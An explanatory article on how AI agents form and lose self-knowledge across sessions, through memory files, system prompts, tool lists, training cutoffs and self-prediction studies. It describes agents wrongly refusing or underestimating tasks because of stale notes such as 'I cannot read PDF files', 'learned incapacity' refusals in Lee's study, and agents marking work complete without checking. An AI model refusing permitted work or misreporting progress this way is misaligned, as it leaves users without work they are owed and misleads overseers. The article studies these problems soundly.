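# Memory and self-knowledge in AI agents: how language models learn what they can do, and how that knowledge goes out of date

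## What does a language-model agent carry from one session to the next?

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can use tools and act over many steps. Such agents write and test code, search the web and analyse data, sometimes for hours. An agent begins each run with no recollection of earlier ones. Anything it takes to be true of itself, such as which model it is, what it can do or what it did last week, comes from its training, from text that a person or program has given it, or from a check it makes during the run. These sources differ in age, and some statements in them may be stale, meaning that they were true when written but have since become false.

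### A model with no memory of its own

A language model consists mainly of weights, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so the model's conversations and mistakes don't change them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as a function, *f*(*p*) → *a*, which takes a prompt *p* and returns an answer *a* without changing *f*. The next answer can depend on the last one only if the next prompt includes that last answer. Developers can change the weights by fine-tuning, a further round of training, but this is separate from the agent's ordinary work.

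Companies that sell access to models describe the same behaviour. OpenAI, maker of the GPT models, calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers who build on the company's Claude models resend the full conversation with every request by default. OpenAI can also store conversations on its servers for later use, and Anthropic is testing a service that stores a conversation on its servers until five minutes after the last request. Developers then don't have to resend the text, but storing it does not give the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in a chain of responses as input.

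A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at one time, including its own output. Developers measure it in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text on which the company trained the model. A 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o has a window of 128,000 tokens, and a newer model has a window of a million, according to the specifications in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

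The software around the model, called the harness, assembles each prompt, runs the tools the model calls and manages any memory. Suppose the first prompt is *p*₁ and the model answers with *a*₁, a request to run a command. The harness runs the command, which returns the result *r*₁. The second prompt is *p*₁ followed by *a*₁ and *r*₁, the third adds *a*₂ and *r*₂, and so on. The agent seems to remember everything because the model processes the whole record again at each step. When the record outgrows the context window, the harness has to cut or summarise it, and the agent can then lose information even in the middle of a job.

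A session is one run of an agent, and it starts with a fresh context window. The growing record of the last session is gone from the prompt, and *p*₁ is a new text. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as writing that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". (Usage varies. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, "session" means the stored log of everything that happened, which can outlast the context window. A log of that kind helps the agent only when the harness puts parts of it back into the prompt.)

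To keep information between sessions, an agent therefore needs a memory store, meaning files or a database outside the model. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a simple one. The model requests to view, create or edit a file, and the developer's application carries out the request on the developer's own storage. When the tool is on, the prompt includes an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to record progress, on the assumption that the context window might be reset at any moment.

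### Monday and Tuesday

Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, describe a run that shows what can be lost between sessions. They gave an agent a routine scientific computing task, which was to add a tracer to a genome-analysis workflow. A tracer is a program that records how other software reads and writes data. The agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model. We will call the day of the run Monday.

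By the end of Monday the agent had a working trace. It had tried three ways of installing the tracer before one succeeded. It had also learned that the default compiler could not build the tracer, that the build needed one extra option, and that this input did not require the other software the workflow normally depends on. The work took 50 tool calls and 2.84 million input tokens. The agent wrote down none of its findings, and the transcript was lost when the session ended.

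On Tuesday, a new session with the same task has the same weights and tools but lacks the extra option. Devarajan and colleagues infer that the agent must repeat the search and that it will take as much work as before. The agent does have to search again, because of how the system works, but it might find the right route sooner or later than Monday's agent did, since a model samples its answers partly at random. Devarajan and colleagues also present a rival system for keeping such lessons, so they had reason to pick a run in which the agent forgot.

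According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has an automatic memory, on by default in local sessions, in which it saves notes for its own later use. It does not save something every time, and it skips whatever it could derive again from the code, including debugging fixes. It may well skip a compiler option for the same reason.

Suppose the agent saved this line on Monday: "The tracer needs an extra build option; the default compiler fails." Tuesday's session benefits only if the harness loads that line or the agent opens the file that holds it, and saving the line guarantees neither. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first, and leaves more detailed notes in separate files for the agent to open when it needs them. An Anthropic tutorial describes this arrangement as Claude writing information down and "a later instance of Claude"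 reading it back. Tuesday's agent is like a new employee with a predecessor's handover notes. If the tracer is still on the machine on Tuesday, the agent can also find it by looking there.

A note's accuracy also depends on when the agent writes it. If the agent had written its note after the second failed installation, it might have said, "I cannot install the tracer on this machine." That would have been false by evening, but Tuesday's agent, with no access to the third attempt, would have had little reason to doubt it.

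The lessons lost in the actual run were about a compiler and a tracer, not the agent's own abilities. The imagined note is about ability, but it would pass from one day to the next in exactly the same way.

### What an agent takes to be true of itself

Testing what an agent "knows" or "believes" requires defining those words first. An agent's self-model is what it takes to be true of itself. The evidence for it is what the agent says when asked and what it attempts or declines. This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent has any inner experience.

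An agent's behaviour can reveal a self-model that it never states. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as its context window filled. But behaviour can also mislead, because an agent may decline a task either because it believes it can't do it or because it was instructed not to, and the two refusals can look alike. Researchers need to rule out such an instruction before treating a refusal as evidence of a self-model.

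An agent is a model and its harness together, so "I can search the web" may be true of one agent and false of another with identical weights. An agent's claims about itself fall into five kinds, and different facts determine whether claims of each kind are true.

| Kind of claim | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | "I am Claude Fable 5.1." | Which model the harness is calling |
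| Skills | "I can find the fault in a large program." | How often the agent succeeds at such tasks |
| Available tools | "I can run commands on this computer." | What the harness offers and permits in this session |
| Limits | "I can read a million tokens at once." | The model's specifications and the harness's settings |
| Past work | "I repaired the login page yesterday." | What happened in an earlier session |

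"Skills" here means abilities, though makers of harnesses also use the word for files of instructions that an agent can load. A capability claim is a statement that the agent can or cannot do a given kind of task. Claims about skills are capability claims, and claims about tools and limits imply some, since an agent that cannot run commands cannot run a test suite. A mistake about identity can also lead to false capability claims, because an agent that takes itself for an older model may assume it has that model's weaknesses.

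Some items in the table are easier to find out than others. Someone with access to the harness can look up the model's name, the list of tools and the size of the context window. Skill can't be looked up in this way, because it is a rate of success over many tasks and changes with the help that the harness gives.

An agent may not have produced the past work that its prompt attributes to it. A developer can write the earlier turns of a conversation and label them as the model's own, which Anthropic expressly allows, so those turns may have come from a person or another model. The prompt does not always include a statement's provenance, which is the record of who or what it came from and when.

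### Four sources and their dates

An agent running on a model with a context window of a million tokens might still answer no when asked whether it can read a 400,000-token manual in one go. It might do so because its training data discussed earlier models with smaller windows, because a configuration file written for its predecessor gives a limit of 200,000 tokens, or because a note from last month records a failed attempt. The agent could instead query the provider, the only one of these sources designed to give up-to-date information. Anthropic, for example, runs a service that returns each model's current token limits and capabilities on request.

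What an agent knows from training depends on its model's training cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Claude Fable 5 has a cutoff of January 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the model's release date as 9 June 2026, more than four months later. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out on 1 September. Neither model's training data could include what users and testers wrote about it after its release. The data also grow older while a model remains in use. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5 before June 2027, when its training data will be at least sixteen months old. Replacing the model in a harness changes the cutoff, sometimes by years. The cutoffs in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* range from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for several later models.

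Session-start text is everything the harness puts in the context window before the first request of a session, including any instruction files it loads. The harness may assemble this text seconds before the agent reads it, but each part is only as current as its last revision. The agent can receive a tool list that the harness generated at launch together with a paragraph that someone wrote two models ago.

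Recorded experience is only as current as the moment it was written. Claude Code adds the time of writing to notes that have a standard header, so the user and the agent can see how old they are, but the timestamp doesn't show when anyone last checked the note. Claude Code also deletes old transcripts after a set period, while notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. A conclusion can therefore outlast the record it was based on, and a later session can no longer check how good the evidence was.

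The advantage of a new test is that its result is current. The agent can run a command to check whether a program is installed, or try a small version of the task. One check is often enough for tools and limits, but it reveals much less about skills, because an agent that samples its answers can succeed at one attempt and fail at the next. Testing also takes time and tokens, and a result saved in the memory store can go out of date like any other note.

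### Two ways of being wrong

An agent can overestimate or underestimate what it can do. Researchers measure both errors by comparing a model's stated probability of success with how often it succeeds. The agreement between the two is called calibration.

An agent that overrates its abilities tends to attempt tasks it can't do, and a failed build or a user complaint can then expose the mistake. But the mistake may stay hidden if the agent records a job as finished without checking it. Anthropic advises that agents mark a software feature as complete only after verifying it from end to end, so that later sessions can trust the progress log.

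An agent that underestimates its ability to do a task will decline it or use a more roundabout method, so nothing in the session contradicts its low estimate. If the agent then writes "cannot do this" in its memory store, the next session starts with that claim and no record of a test.

Outdated notes can overstate or understate what an agent can do, depending on what has changed. If an operator removes a tool or withdraws a permission, the notes overstate the agent's abilities, and the agent will usually discover this the next time it tries the task. Notes that a stronger model takes over from a weaker one understate what it can do, and these errors are harder to discover because an agent has the least reason to test claims that it can't do something.

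## Which texts tell an agent about itself when a session starts?

Before a user types anything, the harness has already put together a prompt that may run to tens of thousands of characters. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, reviewed a family of open-source agents and wrote this assembly as a function. With the symbols slightly simplified, it is

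*p*ₛ = *g*(*I*, *M*, *T*, *S*, *C*)

Here *I* is the agent's identity, *M* is what the harness retrieves from long-term memory, *T* is the set of tools, *S* is the descriptions of installed skills (files of instructions for particular tasks) and *C* is the context of the session, such as earlier messages. The first prompt of the session, *p*₁, is the result, *p*ₛ, followed by the user's request. The function *g* is ordinary code that joins texts, so a false statement in *M* gets into the prompt as easily as a true one.

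Different people and programs write these texts and revise them at different times. In the table, "operator" means the person or firm that sets up and runs the agent.

| Text | Who writes it | When it changes | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's provider or the operator | When the author issues a new version | The author |
| Tool definitions | The developers of each tool | When someone adds, removes or updates a tool | The harness checks that the tool exists, but not that its description is right |
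| Instruction files | Users and their colleagues, sometimes the agent | When someone edits them | Anyone who reviews the edits |
| The agent's notes | The agent, in earlier sessions | During any session | Often nobody, unless the user opens them |

### The system prompt

A system prompt is a block of instructions that a provider or operator places before the conversation. Anthropic publishes the ones it uses in its consumer apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt supplies up-to-date information, such as the current date, at the start of every conversation, and the company revises it periodically. Anthropic can change the prompt without releasing a new model. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) points to the page for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lists prompts from 15 October 2025 and 18 January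 2026.

Anthropic uses its consumer system prompt to give the model its name and version. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison describes asking Claude Opus 4 which model it was through Anthropic's API, where that prompt is absent. It answered that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, but gave no version. This is only one answer, but it is consistent with the model getting its version from the prompt. An operator who builds an agent through the API has to supply the version some other way.

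The prompt also deals with the training cutoff. Claude Opus 4.7's knowledge is reliable up to January 2026, and Willison reports that Anthropic then removed a line identifying the president of the United States. Earlier models had needed the line because their older training data would otherwise lead them to deny the fact. The same method works for correcting what a model believes about itself.

Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, includes a notice about two other Anthropic models. The company suspended access to them on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. According to the notice, these events came after the training cutoff, so Claude "knows about them only from this notice", and things may have developed since. The notice therefore gives the model both the source of the information and a reason to look for something newer.

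Anthropic also warns Claude that its product information may be out of date. In the published system prompt for Opus 5, the company lists the places where people can use Claude, then adds that the model's product knowledge ends there and that "details may have changed". The prompt for Opus 4.8, the preceding version, has the same wording. In an older edition of its *system prompts*, Anthropic listed the exact identifiers of current models, including claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, and warned that products might have changed since the last edit. The company has to update such a list whenever it releases a model.

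These passages cover identity, products and the limits of the model's knowledge, but not how well the model performs a task such as repairing code. They come from chat apps, and Anthropic does not publish the equivalent text for Claude Code, so outsiders can't compare what the company tells the same model in the two settings.

### Tool definitions

A tool definition usually consists of a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments the tool accepts. Anthropic leaves these descriptions out of its published prompts. Willison obtained them by asking Claude to list all its tools and copy each description exactly. Claude could answer because the definitions were in its context window, so a model can describe its tools accurately even if it learned nothing about them in training.

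Tool definitions are usually the most current part of the session-start text, because the harness builds the list from the tools it has enabled. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and reach through messaging apps. Before it builds the prompt, it gathers live facts, for example which tools are available and whether the agent is running in a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what the agent can access), according to OpenClaw's *System prompt*. It also inserts the model's name, taken from the running system.

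Even an up-to-date tool list can mislead an agent. A developer may describe a tool as able to "read documents" even though it fails on scanned pages, and a tool that needs a password stays on the list after the password expires. The agent learns of either problem only when it calls the tool.

OpenClaw puts the tool section after the workspace files, the opposite of the order in the table above, to reduce cost and save time. Providers can reuse their processing of the beginning of a prompt if it is identical to the beginning of the previous one, so OpenClaw puts the text that changes least at the front. On some connections, it also leaves the whole original prompt in place when something changes and adds the revised sections later in the conversation. The context window then contains both the old and new versions of those sections, and the agent has to follow the later ones.

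### CLAUDE.md and auto memory

At the start of a session, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md files, which people write, and auto memory files, which the agent writes. Anthropic suggests that users put build commands, coding conventions and the project layout in CLAUDE.md, and add a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. These added lines record the weaknesses of whichever models people were using, and they stay in the file when the model changes.

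An organisation, a user and a project can each have a CLAUDE.md. The harness joins all the files that apply, starting with the broadest, and delivers them as a user message after the system prompt. A later file does not cancel an earlier one. If two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily", according to the documentation, and Anthropic asks users to look for conflicts.

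Suppose a user's own file contains the line "You can publish to the company server" and the project's file contains "You cannot publish to the company server." The agent may follow either line. Whether it can publish depends on the server and on Claude Code's permission settings, which the software enforces whatever the model decides. For this reason, Anthropic calls CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration." An agent can therefore be wrong about its permissions even when they are enforced correctly.

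The file's name also doesn't reliably show who wrote a given line. The /init command has Claude examine the project and draft the first CLAUDE.md, and a user can tell Claude to add a line at any time. Teams normally keep the project's file under version control, which records the author and date of every edit, but the text the model reads doesn't include this history. Claude Code also removes block-level HTML comments before loading the file, so a maintainer's comment such as "added in March for an older model" is visible to colleagues but isn't loaded for the agent.

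Auto memory has four categories: facts about the user, feedback on the agent's work, project decisions, and pointers to outside information. None is for the agent's own abilities, though a claim about them could still be saved as feedback, for example after a user tells the agent to stop trying something.

The loading limit of 200 lines or 25 kilobytes applies only to the memory index, MEMORY.md. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file in full at launch if it is no larger than 4 megabytes. When the index nears its limit, the harness reminds the agent to shorten it and to merge or drop stale entries. If the agent goes over the limit anyway, the harness saves the file, returns an error and leaves out the excess at the next load. So an agent that adds "the earlier note about the compiler is wrong" at the bottom of an overlong index may start its next session with the earlier note but not the correction.

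The agent can write auto memory notes without anyone's approval. The notes stay on one machine, so colleagues who review every change to the project's CLAUDE.md may never see them.

### OpenClaw's workspace files

OpenClaw divides its text about the agent among more files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, SOUL.md sets the persona, tone and boundaries, while IDENTITY.md gives the agent's name, "vibe" and emoji. AGENTS.md contains the operating rules and instructions for using memory. MEMORY.md holds curated lasting facts and decisions, separate from the daily notes. USER.md describes the user, and OpenClaw recommends leaving its entries undated. This keeps the file short, but the agent can't tell whether a preference is a day or a year old.

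In the documentation shipped with OpenClaw release 2026.6.9, TOOLS.md was a separate file of notes about local tools. In the current documentation, it is a section of AGENTS.md. The notes don't affect which tools are available. Pirch and colleagues similarly write that the identity files in all the agents they studied steer the model's output but give it no new abilities. Writing "I can send email" in SOUL.md doesn't give the agent an email tool, nor does writing "I cannot send email" disable an existing one.

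OpenClaw normally inserts these files in the system prompt on the first turn of a new session, so the agent does not have to decide to read them. By default it inserts at most 20,000 characters from any one file and 60,000 in total. It cuts longer files, marks the cut, and adds a notice that some files are incomplete and that the agent should open them directly. The notice does not name the files, so the agent has to look for the cut marks to find out whether part of its rules or memories is missing.

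One agent can also start with different accounts of itself in different places. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md only in the main private session, to keep personal details out of group chats, and the sub-agents that it starts for parts of a task get only AGENTS.md. A false capability claim in MEMORY.md could therefore make an agent refuse in a private chat what it does without hesitation in a group. (When OpenClaw runs on top of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it usually leaves MEMORY.md out of the prompt and has the agent search it.)

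*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the default files from an April 2026 release of OpenClaw. The default SOUL.md includes the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory." The default AGENTS.md instructs the agent to update AGENTS.md, TOOLS.md or a skill file whenever it learns a lesson. So in OpenClaw, as in Claude Code, the agent can write the rules that its later sessions take as given.

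OpenClaw's developers also use the system prompt to discourage the agent from wrongly saying that OpenClaw cannot do something. They write that a missing tool or a failed call reflects the current session, and they instruct the agent to check a status tool and the documentation before making such a claim. They also rank the documentation above memory notes as a source on how OpenClaw works. These instructions cover the abilities of the harness, not the skills of the model. The developers do not report in the documentation how often models follow them.

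If an agent wrongly refuses a task, its operator may be unable to find out which text led to the refusal. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed a February 2026 version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. They found that OpenClaw does not permanently store the context it assembles for the model. A list of the inserted files, with character counts, sometimes survives, but it may reflect only the latest state. Investigators can often recover an old version of a file from the transcript if the agent read or edited it, but not if the user changed it directly in a text editor.

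### How far does the text govern behaviour?

Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of these files by putting thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents. One agent had the default files and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others were meant to differ from it only in SOUL.md, four only in the model, and four only in AGENTS.md. The harness prompted each agent to read posts and reply about every 20 minutes for a week, or roughly 400 times.

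The researchers counted words per post or comment, phrases that signal disagreement (such as "however" or "I disagree"), and the communities each agent took part in.

| What differed | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona file (4 agents) | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model (4 agents) | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules (4 agents) | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |
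| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 11 | 8 |

The persona file had by far the largest effect on length. The most talkative persona, Explainer, wrote 28 times as many words per post as the tersest, Oracle. This was to be expected, because Oracle's file included the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", while Explainer's called for complete answers to every question. The four rules files contained mostly advice about caution, initiative and memory, so their smaller effect on length doesn't show that AGENTS.md is a weaker place to put an instruction. A fair comparison would require putting the same sentence in the persona file and in AGENTS.md.

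The agents did not follow everything they read, either. Two of the rules agents, Ghost and Sentinel, had identical instructions to prefer short responses and to think carefully before joining new communities. Ghost still wrote slightly longer posts than the default agent and took part in eleven communities, more than any other agent in the study, while Sentinel took part in four. The two were meant to differ only in memory, so the researchers wiped Ghost's files before each run and kept Sentinel's. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory forms no habit of returning to the same places, but with one agent of each kind, the difference could also be chance.

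Wilson and colleagues report figures suggesting that the model affected how many communities an agent joined, although they conclude that it had surprisingly little effect. With the same default files, the agent on Gemini took part in eight communities, while the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each stayed in one.

The wording of the wake-up message might explain part of it. The persona agents and the default agent received instructions to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the rules agents to follow their AGENTS.md rules, and the model agents only to engage with the platform. This probably strengthened the effect of the persona files, and it means no group differed from all the others in just one respect.

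The study also had only one agent in each condition, so hundreds of posts from that agent can't show how much a second agent with the same files would have differed. OpenClaw kept one continuing session for each agent and summarised it when the context window filled, so the 400 runs were not fresh sessions in the sense used here. Ghost may therefore still have had earlier conversations in its context window after the researchers wiped its files.

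The study measured style and participation, and none of the files contained a false statement about what the agent could do. The study came closest to testing a flat prohibition with Oracle, which was instructed never to ask questions. Oracle asked none, while the default agent, on the same model, asked about eight per 100 sentences. A sentence such as "I cannot open this kind of file" might have a similar effect, since the agent can comply by not trying. But GPT-5.4 also asked no questions, and its files contained no such rule, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which sentence caused it.

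### An invented example: the document agent

In this invented example, an insurance office runs an agent that sorts and summarises incoming documents. In September 2026 the office replaced the agent's model, Model A, with a newer one, Model B, and left all the files in place. On 7 October the session-start text contains five statements about the agent.

| Claim | Author | Date | Evidence | What would make it false |
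|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I run on Model B." | The harness, from its settings | 7 October 2026, at launch | The model name in the harness's request | The provider redirects the request to another model |
| "I can extract text from scanned letters." | The developer of the text-recognition tool | May 2026 | The developer's tests | The tool's licence lapses, or the office withdraws permission |
| "I can take in about 150 pages at once." | An office employee, in an instruction file | February 2026 | The specifications of Model A | A model with a different context window takes over |
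| "I cannot read PDF files." | Model A, in its notes | 12 March 2026 | One failed call | The agent succeeds in reading an ordinary PDF |
| "I have summarised all of last month's claims." | Model B, in its notes | 29 September 2026 | A progress log that nobody compared with the folder | A claim from August has no summary |

The agent reads only the first column, unless an author included the rest. All five sentences begin with "I", though the current model wrote only one. The third may have been false since Model B arrived in September, and no one at the office had a reason to open the file. The fifth may be true as Model B meant it but still mislead an agent that reads it in October, because Model B used "last month" to mean August and the agent would take it to mean September.

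The PDF claim has the weakest evidence and the widest scope. One call could have failed because the file was damaged or needed a password, because the reading tool was down that day, or because the harness had no such tool in March. Only the last would have justified a general claim, and only about the harness rather than the model.

A customer sends a PDF. The current tool list includes a document reader whose description mentions PDF files. The prompt therefore contains a developer's tool description that conflicts with a note from a model the office no longer uses. If the agent follows the note, it asks the customer for a plain-text copy, the customer sends one, and the summary turns out well. The customer has done extra work, and the note remains for the next session.

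If the agent tries the document reader instead, a single success disproves the note, because "cannot" allows no exceptions. A failure would prove much less, since this file might also be damaged. If Model A had written "a call to open this file failed on 12 March", the sentence would still be true in October and would have given the agent no reason to refuse the customer's file.

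## What does training teach a model about itself?

Any employee in the insurance office could have opened the file containing the false note about PDFs and corrected it. An agent also has beliefs about itself that its model learned in training and that aren't written in any file. To change those, a developer has to retrain the model or put a correction in the prompt.

In pretraining, the first of two broad stages of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The text includes news reports, research papers and complaints about AI systems, but these cover only systems that existed before the training cutoff, so none of them are about the new model.

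In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model on example conversations and rewards the answers that human raters or other models rate highly. The model learns a name, the role of an assistant and habits of self-description, such as beginning a refusal with "As an AI, I can't". The developer can write the name into the examples but can't include the finished model's success rates, because they can't be measured until training ends.

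### How far behind is the text?

Claude Fable 5's knowledge of AI was out of date at release by more than the four months or so since its cutoff, because most text about AI describes systems that were already old at the cutoff. Estimates from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, give a sense of the size of the gap. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

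In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even a full 20% reduction would leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, more than four times the figure for 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours.

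A model with a training cutoff of January 2026 could have been trained on a few weeks of discussion of Opus 4.5 and almost three years of discussion of GPT-4, whose time horizon METR puts at under four minutes. Much of the older text may have been accurate about GPT-4, but a model that judges its own abilities by it will greatly underestimate them. METR's figures show how quickly such text goes out of date, but METR did not ask the models to estimate their own abilities.

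### Names and versions

Errors about identity are easy to measure because researchers know the right answer. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. These claims came up in attempts to extract the models' hidden instructions, so the rate in ordinary conversation may differ. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, the models that named the wrong developer mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A likely reason is that other developers' training data contain many answers written by these companies' models, and those answers include the names.

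Models identify their family more reliably than their exact version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact name. The study used the providers' APIs, as Willison did in his test of Claude Opus 4. All four models are now more than a year old.

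A model that knows only the name of its model family may assume that what it read about its predecessors is true of itself. Its training cutoff should also cause errors about the date and about newer models. The line about the US president in Anthropic's older system prompts is anecdotal evidence of this, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur. An agent might also overestimate how long a job will take it, because its training text mostly records how long such jobs take people. This is a guess based on the training data, and tests of whether a model knows its name can't confirm it.

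### Saying "I cannot"

Post-training also teaches a model when to refuse, and models often refuse by saying they are unable to do the task. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, uses "learned incapacity" to describe a model that says it cannot do a kind of analysis it readily performs on other subjects. The term adapts "learned helplessness", which psychologists use for an animal or person that stops trying to escape harm after being unable to escape it before.

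Lee studied an 86-turn conversation in Korean with one unnamed commercial model. The model analysed the South Korean market for AI hiring start-ups in detail. When asked for a similar judgement of its own provider, it replied that it had no access to internal documents. Lee pointed out that it judged other companies freely, and it replied that this was "an obvious inconsistency". Lee sorted the replies into normal answers, refusals and descriptions of the model's own role. Most were normal answers until about turn 30, and refusals and role descriptions became more frequent as questions about the provider accumulated.

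The sessions Lee selected are weak evidence that training gives models false beliefs about their skills. Lee chose them because they contained such refusals, so they don't measure how common the pattern is. The model probably did lack access to its provider's internal documents, and its analysis of a start-up market doesn't prove that it could have judged the provider without them. A hidden instruction in the system prompt could have produced the same refusals. The model's admission is also weak evidence, because models often back down when a user presses them.

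Lee also describes the refusals with a formula, in which the tendency to refuse is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*A* − *C*)))

where *A* is the pressure to comply with policy, *C* is the model's competence and *β* sets how sharply *P* responds to the difference. Lee did not measure *A* or *C* separately, but worked backwards from the labelled replies to the difference between them. Lee then chose a smoothing setting that gave role descriptions an average probability of about 0.5 in the turns labelled as such, and read this middling value as a sign that the model was in transition between two states. The value follows from the setting, so it can't support that reading. Lee does acknowledge that the choice was interpretive, and makes no claim about causes or about other models.

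*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) gives broader evidence that models expect to refuse more often than they do. It tested 15 models on about 1,000 questions, some harmless and some about crime or danger. Each model first predicted whether it would answer a question. It then received the question in a second session, and in a third it judged whether its own reply had answered the question. For nearly every model, most of the wrong predictions were of refusals that did not happen. The test measures a model's willingness to answer rather than its skill, and the result depends on each model's judgement of its own replies.

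In another trial, this one about ability, Ezra and colleagues asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong. Nearly all the models then answered their own questions correctly. A small Llama model chose "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might incorrectly pick Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant because, it said, it would have to recall a very precise number. These explanations sound like common remarks about the weaknesses of language models, but they were wrong about the models that gave them.

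### Predicting one's own answers

The benchmark's two other tests also asked models to make predictions about themselves. In one, a model listed five words it associated with a target word, then predicted in a new session which words had been on its list. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other, models ranked four exam questions by how hard each would be for them. Larger models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order, and smaller ones about 60%.

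Only three of the 15 models averaged above 66.7% over the three tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest on ordinary benchmarks, averaged 50%. Formatting mistakes may explain part of these low scores, because Ezra and colleagues counted any reply in the wrong format as an error.

Even a high score on such a test would not establish self-knowledge. If a question is hard for every model, a model can rank it as the one it is least likely to answer correctly without knowing anything specific to itself. To find out whether a model knows something about itself that an outsider doesn't, researchers have to compare its predictions of its own performance with an outsider's predictions.

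Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed such a comparison in *Looking Inward*. They define introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" does not qualify, because the developer probably put it in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" does not qualify if the model received many corrections on such problems, because another model could draw the same conclusion from the corrections. Without them, the statement might count as introspection.

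Their main experiment had four steps.

1. They gave a first model thousands of short prompts and recorded its answers.
2. They fine-tuned that model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second letter, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money.
3. They fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples to predict the first model's answers.
4. They tested both on kinds of prompts that neither had seen in this training, and did not let either write out its reasoning.

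Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o was correct about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was correct about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Superior general ability can't explain the result, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training data didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

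The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how their answers varied. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, so a model that predicts its own answers well should give "a" a probability of 70%. On a test like this, training Llama on its own answers cut the average error from 23.0 to 8.7, although the training examples contained only its most likely answer to each prompt. Training it on another model's answers cut the error only to 21.3.

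In a further experiment, a model's predictions about itself partly updated when its behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new information about how it now behaved. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

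Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their own behaviour by simulating themselves. For example, a model asked for the second letter of the answer it would give may internally compute the word and then pick out the letter. A prediction made this way can't be out of date, because the model computes it when asked. But this mechanism is a hypothesis, and the researchers looked only at behaviour.

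The method failed on longer answers. The models did no better than always guessing the most common result when predicting the length of a reply, the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Training on self-prediction did not consistently improve results on broader tests of self-knowledge.

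Before the special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. An ordinary deployed model, without that training, may therefore be unable to do what these models learned to do. The experiment shows that training can bring out some inside knowledge about short answers, but an agent repairing a program may write thousands of tokens and respond to dozens of tool results.

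### Is the description about this model?

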